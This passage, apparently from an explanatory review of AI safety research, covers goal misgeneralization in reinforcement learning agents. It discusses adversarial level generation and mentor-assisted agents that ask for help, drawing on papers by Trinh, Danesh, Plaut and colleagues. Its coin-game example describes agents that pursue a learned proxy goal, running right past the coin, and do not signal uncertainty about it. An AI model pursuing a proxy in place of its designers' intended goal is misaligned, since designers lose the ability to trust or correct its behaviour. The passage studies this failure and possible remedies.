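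Without the true best scores, the adversary has to estimate regret from the highest score the agent has reached in a level so far. This worked badly in the game with keys. The separating levels had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high score in them by luck, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. With these estimates, the most advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on a quantity that is hard to measure in complicated tasks.

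The method also requires an adversary that can find or create levels that separate the goals. When the original levels included none, an adversary that could only replay levels, or change them in ways that kept the goals together, could not produce one. An adversary that could move the cheese away from the corner was able to prevent the failure. Designers therefore need a simulator or level editor that can produce situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, but they don't have to know in advance what the proxy is.

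The reward must also be correct in those situations. The program that runs the coin game rewards the agent for touching the coin, even in levels nobody thought about when writing it. If the designers wanted an agent that covers distance, training against regret would teach it to collect coins even more reliably. The adversary can find the levels where the goals conflict, but people still have to decide what the agent should do there. The paper acknowledges this limit and suggests treating the intended goal as uncertain in these rare levels.

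### Agents that ask for help

In the worked example, asking was worth up to 4 points to an agent that knew it faced a choice between two goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents in the coin game notice when they need help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and another, which served as the expert, with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help in a level with a displaced coin, the expert chose that agent's next action.

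The agent needs some signal for when to ask. Trinh and colleagues first tried several measures of how unsure the agent was about its next action. The agent always did better when it could ask than when it acted alone, even if it rarely asked. But it seldom asked when it came to the coin, which is when it should have. It mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

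The researchers also tried a program that flags unusual inputs, applying it either to the picture on the screen or to the network's internal summary of the picture. It worked better on the internal summary than on the picture, in which the coin takes up very few pixels. Neither approach beat an agent that asked the expert for help at random moments. Random asking clearly outperformed the measures of uncertainty and did about as well as the best detector, probably because it brought in the expert early, before the agent had made its mistake.

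Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask for help, this time on the test levels themselves, to see how much better an agent could do. Both did far better than asking at random, and better than the expert alone. The program given the screen asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program given only the first agent's internal summary asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 per cent of the time, against 13.4 per cent when it was not), and it asked mostly near ledges.

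Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal summary does not represent the coin. That fits the earlier finding that adding or removing the coin hardly changed how much reward such an agent expected. If they are right, the agent cannot be unsure whether to get the coin or go right, because only going right affects its calculations. The designers still face the tie, but an agent like this will not alert them to it. Other training methods might produce agents that do represent the coin.

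Asking carried no penalty in these experiments. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the average reward per step for each step under the expert's control. They scored each method at several fractions up to 1, at which an agent that always defers to the expert earns about nothing. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method was the best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen frequency, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In 10 of the 19, a program trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better than the best practical method.

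The agents had no access to the expert during training, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation to choose how readily each agent should ask for help. A deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the novice, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. However, many of the test levels, as in their version of the coin game, were larger or harder than the training levels and did not put two goals in conflict. The results are therefore better evidence about agents that lack skill than about agents that have learned a proxy.

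Some mistakes also cannot be undone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward for ever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent cannot experiment because its first choice is permanent. Giving each action a probability of 1/2 of being the good one accurately describes what the agent knows, but doesn't help it choose.

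*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) explains why small risks matter so much when an agent acts repeatedly. If an agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that an agent could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

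The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. Its central assumption is that what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably the more the states differ. The agent acts alone in familiar states and asks a mentor for help in others. Over time, both its average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking tend to zero. Progress can be extremely slow when describing a state takes many numbers. With ten numbers, the guaranteed average shortfall shrinks in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −1/22, so halving it takes about four million times as many steps.

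In the coin game, whether the agent asks for help depends heavily on how it measures similarity. A level with a displaced coin looks almost the same as a familiar one if the measure compares pixels, so an agent using that measure would carry on without asking. A better measure would have to treat the coin's position as important, and its designer would need some idea of the possible goals. The theorems also judge the agent against its mentor. If the mentor always runs past the coin, an agent that learns to do the same will satisfy the guarantee, even if the designers wanted it to get the coin.
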